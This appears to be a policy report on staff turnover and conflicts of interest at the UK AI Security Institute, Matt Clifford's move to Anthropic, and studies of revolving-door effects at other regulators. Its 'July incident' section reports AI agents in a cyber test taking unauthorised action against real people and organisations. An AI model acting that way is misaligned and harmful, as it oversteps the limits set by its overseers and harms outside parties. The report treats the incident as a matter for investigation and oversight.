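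Beaumont took over around September 2025. He had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence and cyber agency, where he had also worked on the response to terrorist incidents, according to his official biography. Transformer's reporter expected him to strengthen the institute's ties with the intelligence agencies. The institute confirmed his appointment only after Transformer asked about it in October.

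Beaumont was interim director for about eleven months, a long time for a temporary arrangement, and the government did not advertise the permanent job until June 2026. But he could give the institute his full attention, whereas Arvind Raman has had to run the US center alongside the rest of NIST.

Leung's move is the clearest case of a promotion that left an official with less time for the institute. She was governance lead at OpenAI until 2023, when she became the institute's chief technology officer. In August 2025 Starmer also made her his AI adviser, replacing Matt Clifford, who had helped found the institute. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) reported that she would split her time between Downing Street and the institute.

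The arrangement gave the testers a colleague who reported directly to the prime minister. It also gave her duties well beyond testing. When she stepped down a year later, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked her for securing an AI deal with Ukraine and setting up AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for data centres.

### Irving's departure

Irving led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined the institute in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, he gave two main reasons for the move. He thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, and that too few senior researchers were helping governments and companies coordinate. He had also been uneasy at the companies because technical safety work there can speed up AI as well as make it safer.

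In May 2026 he announced that he would leave for family reasons and return to the San Francisco Bay Area. He planned to start a nonprofit for alignment research and remain an adviser to the institute. In his farewell post, *Reflections on AISI*, he called the job his favourite to date.

Irving writes in the post that when he left DeepMind, he assumed he was giving up most technical safety research to advise policymakers, because the companies had the best access to advanced models. He now calls that assumption "a bad take". Some work is easier inside a company, such as experiments that need full-scale training or complete access to a model's internal workings. But he thinks the companies' safety teams choose from a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of culture and groupthink. Nobody knows whether those strategies will be enough, so he wants outside organisations to try others.

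He therefore thinks some of the institute's work is useful because it comes from inside government, such as the advice he gave in his first days on the wording of the safety commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. He thinks other work is useful simply because talented people do it independently of the companies, which they could also do at a nonprofit. When he leaves, the public should lose less of the independent research than of the government advice, and he will keep advising.

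Irving also wrote that friction within government had eased in many ways, because officials who get results by working differently tend to get more freedom. The institute's hiring fits this description. The Civil Service Commission monitored how the institute used its exemption from open competition, then expanded the scheme and later offered it to other organisations.

People don't usually complain in farewell posts, and Irving was also using his to recruit a successor. Still, his praise for the institute is easier to believe because he left for independent research when he could presumably have had a well-paid job at an AI company near his new home.

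His job will be hard to fill. At first he spent about 80 per cent of his advisory time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By the end he spent about the same share spread across most of the institute's research teams. A new chief scientist can read the safety cases, but will need months to learn what each team is doing and where its methods are weak.

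### A new director and a gap in technical leadership

Starmer resigned on 22 June 2026, according to Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026), and Andy Burnham succeeded him about a month later. In August the Labour government appointed Henry de Zoete director of the institute, which had been set up under the Conservatives, and Beaumont returned to GCHQ. De Zoete had advised the government on AI for years and had played a key part in setting up the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. He had also founded a start-up, Look After My Bills.

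Burnikell, who became chief strategy officer at the same time, was promoted from within the institute. According to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he was head of safety in the taskforce that became the institute in 2023, and most recently deputy director of the institute's research unit, where he led the research and evaluation teams. He probably remembers more about how the testing developed than any other current leader.

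The institute's technical side is weaker because neither Leung nor Irving will be there every day to settle disagreements about tests, though both can still answer questions. On 23 September the government announced that Leung would give up both her full-time jobs at the end of the month because of personal circumstances. She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to Ilott's taskforce, with a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

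In June the government advertised for a chief research officer who would run the institute jointly with the director, at equal rank. The Civil Service's *Chief Research Officer* asked for "a significant body of research work in frontier AI". No appointment was public by early December. When de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Burnham at the end of November, they signed as the institute's directors. Burnikell may be covering some of the research officer's work, but apart from his time at the institute, his career has been in government programmes such as the COVID-19 taskforce, not in AI research.

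AISI's team page in March 2025 listed five leaders: Ilott, Leung, Irving, Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal. By October 2026, Ilott and Leung had left their full-time posts and Irving had announced that he was leaving. Summerfield was still a research director in mid-2026. Gal no longer appeared in the institute's shorter list of leaders, though that doesn't prove he had left.

The handover showed at least one sign of strain. The Commons Business and Trade Committee asked in July to meet the institute and got no confirmation for almost two months. The institute then offered a date when Parliament was not sitting. The committee's chair wrote to de Zoete on 7 September, "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). De Zoete had been director for only a few weeks, so he was not responsible for most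 of the delay.

### Money, pay and staff

The institute gets £66 million a year, compared with $10 million for the US center. It also has long-term funding commitments, and its staff have priority access to public supercomputers. The government has backed the institute with £360 million in total, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Star. At the current rate, that would last between five and six years.

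The institute grew from about two dozen researchers to more than 100 technical staff, mostly while its leaders were changing. In October it still reported "over 100" technical staff, so growth may have slowed, or the institute may not have updated the number.

The Star reported that staff below the most senior level can earn up to £145,000, and that many had turned down packages worth millions at AI companies to do what some called a government "tour of duty". People on such tours expect to leave; the head of testing's temporary appointment, for example, ends around April 2027 unless the government extends it.

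Neither the institute nor its department seems to have published figures on how many testers leave or how many go to AI companies. Growth in headcount doesn't show either number, and the known exits are too few to show a pattern. Brigit Goebelbecker, who worked on strategy with the institute's executives, left in October 2026 to run a nonprofit, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*.

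The institute's chair and the prime minister who created it have both had ties to Anthropic. Ian Hogarth, the chair, was an early investor in the company and sold his stake after joining the institute. He probably gave up a large gain, since Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, as of May 2026, investors might soon value it at $900 billion. Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister, became a senior adviser to Anthropic after leaving office. The committee that reviewed the job agreed that he had made numerous decisions in office that affected the AI sector, according to *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*. He no longer had any authority over the institute's testers, but the move makes it easier to suspect that the institute's founders and the company are close.

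### Testing and publishing in 2026

The institute produced its best-known result of the year under an interim director and a part-time chief technology officer. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it published its findings six days later. That month, two ministers warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that AI models were starting to do hacking work that once needed rare expertise.

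AISI reported that the best downloadable models had cyber abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In July the institute's staff warned that low-budget tests can understate what a model can do and that the most informative tests "may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). If they are right, the institute's budget affects how far its results can be trusted.

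The tests themselves are harder to count. Beaumont wrote in December 2025 that his staff had tested more than 30 models, and DSIT (2026) gave the same figure the following July in an annual report covering the year to March. Neither figure shows whether testing sped up or slowed down as the leaders changed.

#### The July incident

On 28 July 2026 the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AI agents in a cyber test had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The staff contained the problem within about an hour, and the institute published a report on 4 August. The agents had misbehaved in 10 of 122 runs of the same exercise, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine involved Mythos 5, a later version of Anthropic's model.

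The institute's staff disclosed that they had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters, and in October they published a second investigation. AISI (2026) found that the incident had caused no real-world harm but still called it serious, and described extensive work since then to make testing more secure. Open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published alongside the institute's October findings.

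Both investigations came from organisations with reputations to protect, and an outside investigator might have asked harder questions about why the institute had allowed the access. But the speed of the first report is good evidence of continuity, because a new prime minister had just arrived and the institute was about to change directors, which could easily have excused a delay. The companies did not seem to lose confidence in the institute either. OpenAI thanked it for identifying and sharing the activity, and said it looked forward to working together again.

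#### Losing access in September

The Institute's access to models proved less secure than its staff or budget. On 24 September, it became public that the White House had asked developers to hold back new models from British testers. The administration wanted to make sure that American systems were secure first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The technology journalist Ross Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that the Financial Times had already revealed that the company had withheld its latest model, and that an opposition leader asked Burnham about it in the Commons.

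The news came a day after the government announced Leung's departure, when de Zoete had been director for less than two months. A more established director probably could not have stopped the White House from making its request, which the administration reversed in October, as The Straits Times reported in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The reason for Anthropic's earlier decision is less clear. Turnover could have played a part in it, since new leaders have had less time to build the relationships that voluntary testing depends on.

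### Why the British institute was more stable

Internal succession helped the UK institute. Every new director or chief strategy officer since 2025 came from within government, and none had to step back from decisions about a former employer, as Collin Burns would have had to at the US center. Ilott and Burnikell also kept their knowledge within government. But the US center had some continuity too, because Paul Christiano stayed until August 2026, and the White House still halted its reports. In Britain, succession has worked better for managers than for scientists.

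Money explains more about the testing. An institute with more than 100 technical staff can keep several kinds of tests going while it looks for a chief scientist, which is harder for a small center. But a large budget doesn't explain why the British institute still publishes its results, since publishing a finished report costs very little.

Political consensus probably matters most, partly because it also produced the institute's funding. Sunak founded the institute, Starmer renamed and funded it, and Burnham kept it when he abolished the department it belonged to. Burnham is the best test of this consensus because, according to Manthorpe in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, he and his team do not see AI as a priority in itself. Even so, he brought Ilott into the centre of government and kept Narayan, who has been responsible for the institute since September 2025, as AI minister.

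The Trump administration also kept its testing center, but the president's advisers took a much closer interest in who ran it and what it published than British politicians did with their institute, especially once the US government was in a dispute with Anthropic. No British government has had a dispute like that with a developer whose models the institute tests. Because Labour never carried out its plan for an arm's-length body, a minister could probably stop the institute's reports without a new law.

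## Matt Clifford: from UK government AI adviser to Anthropic

Matt Clifford, a technology investor who advised two British prime ministers on AI, joined Anthropic in September 2026 to run its relations with governments outside North America. He helped build the taskforce that became UK AISI, though he never ran it, and he now represents a company whose models the institute tests.

### From Downing Street to Anthropic

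The government appointed Clifford the first chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in July 2022, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*. ARIA uses public money to fund risky scientific research that could have large benefits. Clifford remained chair while working on AI policy, first for Rishi Sunak.

Clifford wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 for Keir Starmer, which led to a £500 million fund for British AI companies. Starmer also made him AI opportunities adviser. Clifford left that job in July 2025, after about six months, for personal reasons. The job was unpaid, according to AInauten's *Architect of British government’s AI strategy joins Anthropic*, which relayed a Guardian story.

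Clifford's new job became public on 2 September 2026. He is Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, a full-time post in a policy team of about 70 people, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*. He deals with governments, including Britain's. He wrote that no single actor should make the decisions that shape AI's impact, and that Anthropic took this seriously.

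He planned to remain ARIA's chair as well, and MPs objected mainly to that overlap.

### ARIA's conflict controls

ARIA buys from Anthropic under a commercial licence, as it does from other AI providers, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, which drew on reporting by the start-up news site Sifted. A chair who works for a supplier might learn what the agency is willing to pay, or favour research that uses the supplier's products.

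ARIA's chair can also see confidential information about the companies ARIA funds. Anthropic has been buying start-ups, including a biotech firm for a reported $400 million, and might want to buy some of those companies. The campaigner Tom Darling made this point in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (2026).

Officials learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July, according to a letter to MPs from the science minister, McDonald (2026). The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), which oversees ARIA, then followed the government's code of conduct for board members of public bodies in assessing whether it could reduce the conflict of interest enough for him to stay. In August the department and Clifford agreed that he would recuse himself from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, with safeguards to stop the company from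 gaining an advantage from ARIA's information. Anthropic told Sifted that ARIA's executives handled commercial talks with the company behind an "ethical wall", with outside lawyers. Clifford took no part in the talks and had no access to them.

These controls suit individual deals fairly well. If ARIA wanted to renew its licence, its executives could agree a price without Clifford learning it, but they would still know that the chair of their board worked for Anthropic. Recusal is harder to apply to broad decisions. A new programme on AI for biology, for example, could increase demand for Anthropic's models without anyone mentioning the company.

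BIST was weeks old when it made this judgement. A fortnight after the new government took office, Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, complained that ministers had not explained in detail what abolishing the old science department would mean, according to Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*. An interim permanent secretary, the department's top civil servant, agreed to the controls on Clifford. His first term as ARIA's chair was also ending that summer, which would have been an easy time to look for a successor.

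### Five days in September

On 4 September Onwurah wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Her letter, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), called Clifford's plan to keep both jobs "a clear conflict of interest". She asked four questions:

- How had the government made sure that people could have confidence in ARIA's independence?
- What assessment of the conflict had it made before agreeing that Clifford could stay?
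- What would prevent him from sharing commercially valuable information, even by accident?
- Would the government ever conclude that a conflict was too serious for recusal to manage?

On 6 September, Clifford decided to step down as Aria chair. He announced it the next day, five days after his Anthropic role became public. He wrote in a post that he did not want the new job to become "a distraction from Aria's incredible work" (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). The Guardian reported that he had been "forced to stand down" amid disquiet from senior MPs, but Clifford insisted that no one had asked him to resign, according to openDemocracy.

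Both accounts could be true, because public criticism can make a post impossible to keep even if nobody in government demands a resignation. Clifford already knew what his Anthropic job involved when he planned to stay, and there is no sign that BIST had withdrawn its approval. The criticism was the main change in those five days and probably explains his decision.

On 7 September Liam Byrne, the chair of another committee, wrote to the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), he asked the government to publish its assessments and to say whether it would review its rules on moves between senior policy roles and large technology companies. He also complained that the department had not told his committee directly about the resignation. The government does not seem to have published a reply.

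### The government's reply and the last two months

Clifford said Reynolds had asked him to stay until 6 November while the department looked for a successor. McDonald confirmed the date in his 18 September reply to Onwurah and set out further controls for the transition.

| Subject | Controls by August | Controls until 6 November |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Recusal from those that could benefit Anthropic | Recusal extended to decisions about the wider AI sector that could benefit Anthropic disproportionately |
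| Information | No use of ARIA's information to help Anthropic | The same, and ARIA must also take care over sharing sensitive information about the AI sector |
| Deals | Clifford kept out of ARIA's commercial talks with Anthropic | No new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic |
| Publicity | None described | No use of the chair's position to support Anthropic's profile or fundraising |
| Checks | Review by the department | Review, with fortnightly reports from ARIA |

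The department therefore set stricter controls for two months than it had accepted for an open-ended period. It may only have wanted to reassure MPs, but the change suggests that the August controls were too weak. The ban on partnerships also meant that ARIA could not make a new agreement with a leading AI developer because of its chair's other job.

McDonald explained in his letter what officials had done and when, but he did not include the August assessment or answer Onwurah's question about whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal. He asked officials to consider how the department could manage conflicts better. As of early December, the government does not seem to have announced a new chair or the results of that work, and there is no public sign that Clifford stayed beyond 6 November.

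### The rules on jobs after public office

ARIA's controls dealt with someone holding two posts at once, whereas the Business Appointment Rules cover what people do after they leave government. They apply to former ministers and to Crown servants, including civil servants, diplomats, members of the armed forces and special advisers (ministers' political appointees). The rules are government rules rather than criminal law, unlike the American restrictions on Elizabeth Kelly.

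The rules apply to former ministers and senior civil servants for two years after they leave. For more junior civil servants, the period is one year, according to *Business Appointment Rules for Crown servants*. If a junior tester left UK AISI for an AI company, for example, the tester's own department would normally deal with any application.

The independent Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised on the most senior cases until the government closed it on 13 October 2025. According to a statement by the Cabinet Office minister, Thomas-Symonds (2025), the Civil Service Commission took over cases involving the most senior civil servants and special advisers, and Sir Laurie Magnus, the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards, took over those involving former ministers. Departments still handle the vast majority of applications themselves (Civil Service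 Commission, *Advising on exits*, 2025).

According to *The end of Acoba* (Markson, 2025), ACOBA's last chair, Isabel Doverty, warned that changing the organisations would not be enough. She wanted simpler, stronger rules and more commitment from departments.

Former ministers face the most detailed requirements, set out in the government's *Business Appointment Rules*. They must get Magnus's advice before they accept or announce a job, and former Cabinet members are expected to wait at least three months before starting one. For two years they may not lobby the government or work on bids for its money. They may never use privileged information from their time in office. Magnus can add conditions or advise that a job is unsuitable for the whole two years. Former ministers should also avoid in-house lobbying jobs unless the employer keeps their work separate from its lobbying.

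### Sunak at Anthropic and Microsoft

Sunak's two company jobs show how these rules work for someone they clearly cover. He left office in July 2024. In October 2025, days before it closed, ACOBA advised on his part-time roles at both companies. In both roles, he was to give senior managers his views on economic and geopolitical trends. He said he would donate his pay to a charity he and his wife had founded.

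As prime minister, he had limited dealings with Anthropic. He met its chief executive at a roundtable in May 2023 and may have come across the company at larger events. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on the Anthropic job therefore concluded that nobody could reasonably see it as a reward for his decisions in office.

The government's relationship with Microsoft was closer. As prime minister, Sunak announced the company's £2.5 billion investment in Britain. A later purchasing agreement covers about £9 billion of government spending over five years, according to ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on the Microsoft job. ACOBA again found no reason to think Sunak had made decisions in the hope of a job.

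ACOBA set the same conditions for both roles. Besides the standard limits, Sunak could not start contact with the British government on either company's behalf, because the committee thought this would look like lobbying. He also could not advise on matters where his decisions as prime minister would create a conflict.

Nearly all these limits expired in July 2026, two years after Sunak left office, so they restricted his work at the companies for only about nine months. The ban on using privileged information has no end date. Separate parliamentary rules also bar him from paid lobbying for as long as he is an MP.

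### Why the rules probably missed Clifford

The Business Appointment Rules probably did not apply to Clifford's move. Under *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, the two-year period for senior officials and special advisers runs from their last day of "paid Civil Service employment". Clifford's Downing Street job was unpaid, so the period may never have started. At ARIA he was a board member of a public body, which explains why the department used a different code. McDonald's reply did not mention the Business Appointment Rules.

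If Clifford had been a senior paid special adviser, the rules would have covered him until July 2027. He would have needed advice before taking the job, and conditions like Sunak's would have stopped him from approaching British officials for Anthropic. The company could have assigned Britain to a colleague and had him work on other countries, but it would have lost much of the benefit of his experience.

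British rules therefore restricted Sunak, a former prime minister who gave part-time advice inside a company, but apparently not Clifford, a former adviser whose full-time job is dealing with governments. Stricter treatment for Sunak makes sense because a prime minister has far more power and sees far more secrets. It makes less sense for the rules to depend on whether an adviser was paid, since an unpaid adviser can learn just as much about the government's plans.

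Closing ACOBA did not fix this gap, since it mainly changed who gives advice rather than who needs it. Darling wants the law to require a cooling-off period for anyone who moves from policymaking to the companies their policies affect. This would have applied to Clifford only if it covered unpaid advisers.

### What Anthropic gains from his knowledge

Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, made the strongest practical objection to the move. According to The Next Web, he told The Guardian that taking detailed knowledge of AI policy to a private company soon after leaving government can weaken the state's position when it later argues for caution.

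Suppose ministers ask Anthropic to give UK AISI a new model a month before release, but would privately accept a week. Someone who had recently advised them might guess this, and Anthropic could then offer only a week. A ban on using privileged information would not help much, because nobody can tell whether a good guess came from a secret briefing or from general experience of how ministers negotiate.

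The government signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, when Clifford was probably already advising Starmer. The memorandum covers research with UK AISI and the use of Claude in public services. It is unclear whether Clifford had any part in it, but he would have been well placed to learn what the government wanted from AI companies.

Some of that knowledge is now out of date. ACOBA gave weight to the same point in Sunak's case, citing the 14 months since he left office and the change of government. Clifford joined Anthropic about 14 months after leaving Downing Street, when Britain had a new prime minister and new departments. However, his knowledge of ARIA was current, and his personal contacts will stay useful for longer than his knowledge of policy.

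According to The Next Web, no one has publicly accused Clifford of doing anything improper. Officials knew about the job a month before the public did, and both ARIA and Anthropic say the separation of commercial talks worked. The head of the Startup Coalition, a trade body for the start-ups that Darling fears will lose out, called the hire "exciting".

This is a good defence of Clifford's conduct, but it doesn't address Onwurah's objection. A conflict of interest exists when someone has competing duties, whether or not they act improperly. Outsiders also could not check the controls, because the department had not published them before he resigned.

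### Trust in the testing body

Clifford did not run UK AISI or its tests, so his move gives no reason to doubt any particular result from the institute. But it adds to the impression of closeness to Anthropic that Sunak's job there and Ian Hogarth's former stake in the company had already created.

The institute's report on its July testing incident is some evidence against favouritism. The institute disclosed that most of the misbehaving agents ran on an Anthropic model, which it would have had good reason to leave out if it had wanted to protect the company.

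These connections also did not guarantee access to Anthropic's models. Before the White House's September request, the company withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. It released the model to approved partners on 1 September, the day before Clifford's job became public. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that comparable American organisations did get access. It was the first time the institute had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the decision raised fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier models.

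Anthropic gave no public reason for skipping the tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, and there is no evidence that Clifford was involved. But British officials may now raise questions such as access to future models with his team. He knows better than most people at Anthropic why the institute wants models early. That could make him a useful ally for the testers or a well-informed negotiator for the company, and outsiders will struggle to tell which while those talks are private.

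## What studies of other public agencies found about job moves and turnover

Older agencies offer evidence on whether the chance of a company job changes how officials behave, which a single case such as Elizabeth Kelly's move to Anthropic can't show. Hundreds of their staff make thousands of recorded decisions, and some later join the firms they dealt with. Researchers have also measured how many officials leave after elections, and what happens to public services when many leave at the same time.

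### Two predictions about officials who may leave

The capture hypothesis is that officials treat a company leniently because they hope to work there. The human-capital hypothesis is that officials work harder because they want employers to notice their skill.

The prospect of a job in industry can make officials tougher or more lenient, depending on what employers are paying for, according to *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014), which draws on two economic models from 1995. If companies want technical knowledge, officials who hope for a job have reason to acquire it and show it through tough enforcement. If companies want contacts inside the agency, or are repaying a favour, the same officials have reason to be lenient or to spend their time networking.

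Both hypotheses can be true of the same person. An AI tester might examine most models thoroughly to impress the industry, but soften a report about the company they most want to join. To separate the two effects, researchers need to know who made each decision and where that person later worked. They can then compare people who left with colleagues who stayed to see whether the leavers worked harder overall. They can also compare how each leaver treated their future employer with how they treated other firms, to check for favouritism.

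These comparisons can still mislead. If a tester finds few faults in a company's model and joins the company a year later, the tester may have been hoping for a job, or the model may have been good and the tester may have admired its developers. Researchers therefore look for something that changes officials' job prospects without changing the quality of the firms' work, such as a recession.

### Evidence that officials work harder

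The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices American securities markets, and many of its lawyers leave for private law firms. deHaan and colleagues traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By 2011, 31 per cent of the lawyers had joined private firms. The researchers measured how hard the lawyers pursued each case by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the lawyers charged the company's chief executive.

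As a group, lawyers who left for law firms differed little from the rest. But those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC had been tougher on all three measures. When a lawyer's future firm had defended two cases in the sample instead of one, damages were 28 per cent higher, criminal proceedings were 6.8 per cent more likely, and charges against the chief executive were 7.4 per cent more likely. This fits the human-capital hypothesis, because those firms had the most use for someone who knew how the SEC works.

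On some measures, however, enforcement was weaker when these lawyers worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or when they later joined firms with many former SEC staff. Contacts may have mattered more in those jobs.

The study covers only cases that the SEC had decided to bring. A lawyer who wanted to help a future employer could have let an investigation drop before then. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, raised this problem with The New York Times, saying that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation. AI testing bodies also make important choices early, when they decide which models to test and which dangers to look for.

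In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used about 35,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators to compare job moves with the number of severe enforcement orders in each state and year. More officials left for the private sector when enforcement was strict, whereas fewer should have left if they were trading leniency for jobs.

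Lucca and colleagues thought this fitted a third explanation, which they call "regulatory schooling", in which officials may favour complicated rules because their knowledge of those rules will be worth more when they leave. David Sacks's complaint about Anthropic is closer to this than to ordinary capture, because he accused the company of wanting too much regulation. However, the researchers called their evidence "admittedly naïve", and their data cover how many people left but not how any of them treated a particular bank.

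### Evidence that they favour future employers

Patent examiners decide whether an inventor gets exclusive rights to an invention, and many leave to join the law firms that file applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) studied more than a million applications to the US patent office. The office assigns applications almost at random within each specialist group, so examiners can't choose easy cases from firms they like. Even so, examiners who changed jobs had granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent (8.5 to 11.9 percentage points) more patents to the firms that later hired them than to other firms.

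A business school's magazine, Chicago Booth, noted that such figures alone cannot show that examiners were hoping for a job. A law firm might simply hire an examiner it had found pleasant to deal with. Tabakovic and Wollmann ran several further tests that make this explanation less likely:

- Examiners were also lenient towards other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, by about 5 percentage points when the researchers allowed for differences between examiners and between cities.
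- Their leniency towards future employers averaged about 7 percentage points in years of weak job growth and 16 in strong years.
- Examiners who later left granted more patents to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to take jobs. Examiners who stayed did not.
- Later patents cited the ones granted to future employers 21 to 27 per cent less often, so the examiners had probably approved weaker applications.

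This could happen without a secret deal, because an examiner may only be avoiding a quarrel with someone they will soon ask for a job. The study also contains some support for the human-capital hypothesis, because the other patents these examiners granted received 6 to 9 per cent more citations than patents their colleagues granted.

Credit-rating analysts work for private agencies but face the same temptation, since the firms they rate often hire them. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, compared analysts' ratings with those of other agencies. They found that analysts had inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, but found no evidence of inflated ratings for other firms. The effect was about a tenth of a standard deviation, which Tabakovic and Wollmann call modest.

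The most complete study, Kempf's *The Job Rating Game* (2019), linked 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's to 24,406 ratings from 2000 to 2009. A separate team at Moody's later corrected the ratings, so analysts couldn't hide their own mistakes. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than comparable colleagues were 78 per cent more likely to get a job at a prestigious investment bank whose deals Moody's rated.

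Kempf also found that a rise of one standard deviation in an analyst's chance of getting a bank job, for reasons outside the analyst's control such as a surge in hiring, made ratings 38 to 44 per cent more accurate. However, analysts who had been optimistic about one bank's deals were more likely to get a job at that bank. According to ProMarket, these analysts' ratings of their future employers became less accurate in their last year at Moody's.

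### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what the studies measured.

| Study | People who changed jobs | Their work in general | Their treatment of future employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| deHaan and colleagues | SEC lawyers | Tougher, if they joined firms that specialised in SEC cases | Not measured directly |
| Lucca and colleagues | Bank regulators | More left when enforcement was strict | Not measured |
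| Tabakovic and Wollmann | Patent examiners | Patents cited slightly more often | More patents granted, of lower quality |
| Cornaggia and colleagues | Credit analysts | No inflation of other firms' ratings | Inflated ratings |
| Kempf | Moody's analysts | More accurate | Optimism about a bank's deals made a job there more likely |

Most of the studies that found no favouritism looked at officials' work as a whole, while those that compared one firm with another found some. So the chance of a company job may well make officials better at their work in general but less reliable when they deal with the company they hope to join.

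The SEC and the patent office also differ in what future employers want from their staff. An SEC lawyer's future firm may be glad to hire someone who was a formidable opponent, since its clients pay the damages. A law firm that files patents wants the examiner to approve its applications. Supervision matters too. Patent examiners mostly decide alone and their supervisors rarely check closely, while an SEC case has more than two lawyers on average and ends up in public court records.

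The results may also depend on seniority. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) describes research on the SEC's enforcement staff as inconclusive and looks at the agency's leaders instead. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) cites an argument that moves by heads of SEC divisions may expose regulators to cultural biases. Lucca and colleagues cite a 1986 study of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting. It found that commissioners who later worked in the industry voted more in its favour during their final year.

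There is less research on people who move from industry into government. deHaan and colleagues had data on earlier jobs for 195 combinations of lawyer and case, and found that lawyers from private firms were neither softer nor tougher than the rest. That is mildly reassuring about testers who come from AI companies. But a lawyer from a large firm has worked for many clients, whereas a researcher from Anthropic has worked for one of the few companies the government tests.

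### Turnover after elections

Turnover can do harm even if no official favours a future employer, because departing staff take their knowledge with them. The clearest evidence comes from Brazilian towns, where mayors have wide influence over public jobs. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compares towns where a new party narrowly won with towns where the governing party narrowly held on. These towns should be similar in most other ways, so later differences are probably due to the change of party.

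When a new party took power in Brazilian towns, it replaced both managers and front-line staff across several services. *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption*, by Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, reports that the share of new employees was 11 percentage points higher than in towns where the party didn't change. A year after the election, pupils scored 0.08 standard deviations lower in fourth grade and 0.05 lower in eighth, according to the American Economic Association's *Political turnover and education quality in Brazil* (2022). Those drops would move a pupil from the middle of the range to about the 47th percentile in fourth grade and the 48th in eighth.

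Schools that the town government did not run showed no such fall. This suggests that replacing school staff caused it, because a town-wide change should have affected every school. Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the main results with only minor differences. New staff can sometimes help by replacing entrenched staff, but in these schools the loss of experience seems to have mattered more.

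The American civil service is much better protected from politics. Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*, examined career records from 1988 to 2011. Their data cover 3.5 million employees and four changes of president, according to NBER's *Bureaucratic 'Churn' after Presidential Elections*. A new president had little effect on agencies' workforces as a whole. The effect was largest among senior career staff in agencies whose outlook differed from the president's.

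Political factors raised turnover among those senior staff by 30.9 per cent in some agencies during a president's first three years, so about 131 left for every 100 who would normally have done so. The researchers suggest that senior officials leave when they lose influence over policy or dislike its new direction. Most junior staff rarely deal with political appointees and have less influence to lose.

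*Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, by Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, found no political cycle in civil service turnover between 1997 and 2019, but did find one among political appointees. The two studies' findings are consistent for the workforce as a whole. Their findings may conflict for senior staff, or an average across the whole civil service may not show the departures of a small number of senior people.

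Bolton and colleagues also found tentative evidence that vacancies at the top encourage the next rank of managers to stay in the hope of promotion. A vacancy can therefore help an agency keep some experienced managers for a while.

### How far this applies to AI testing

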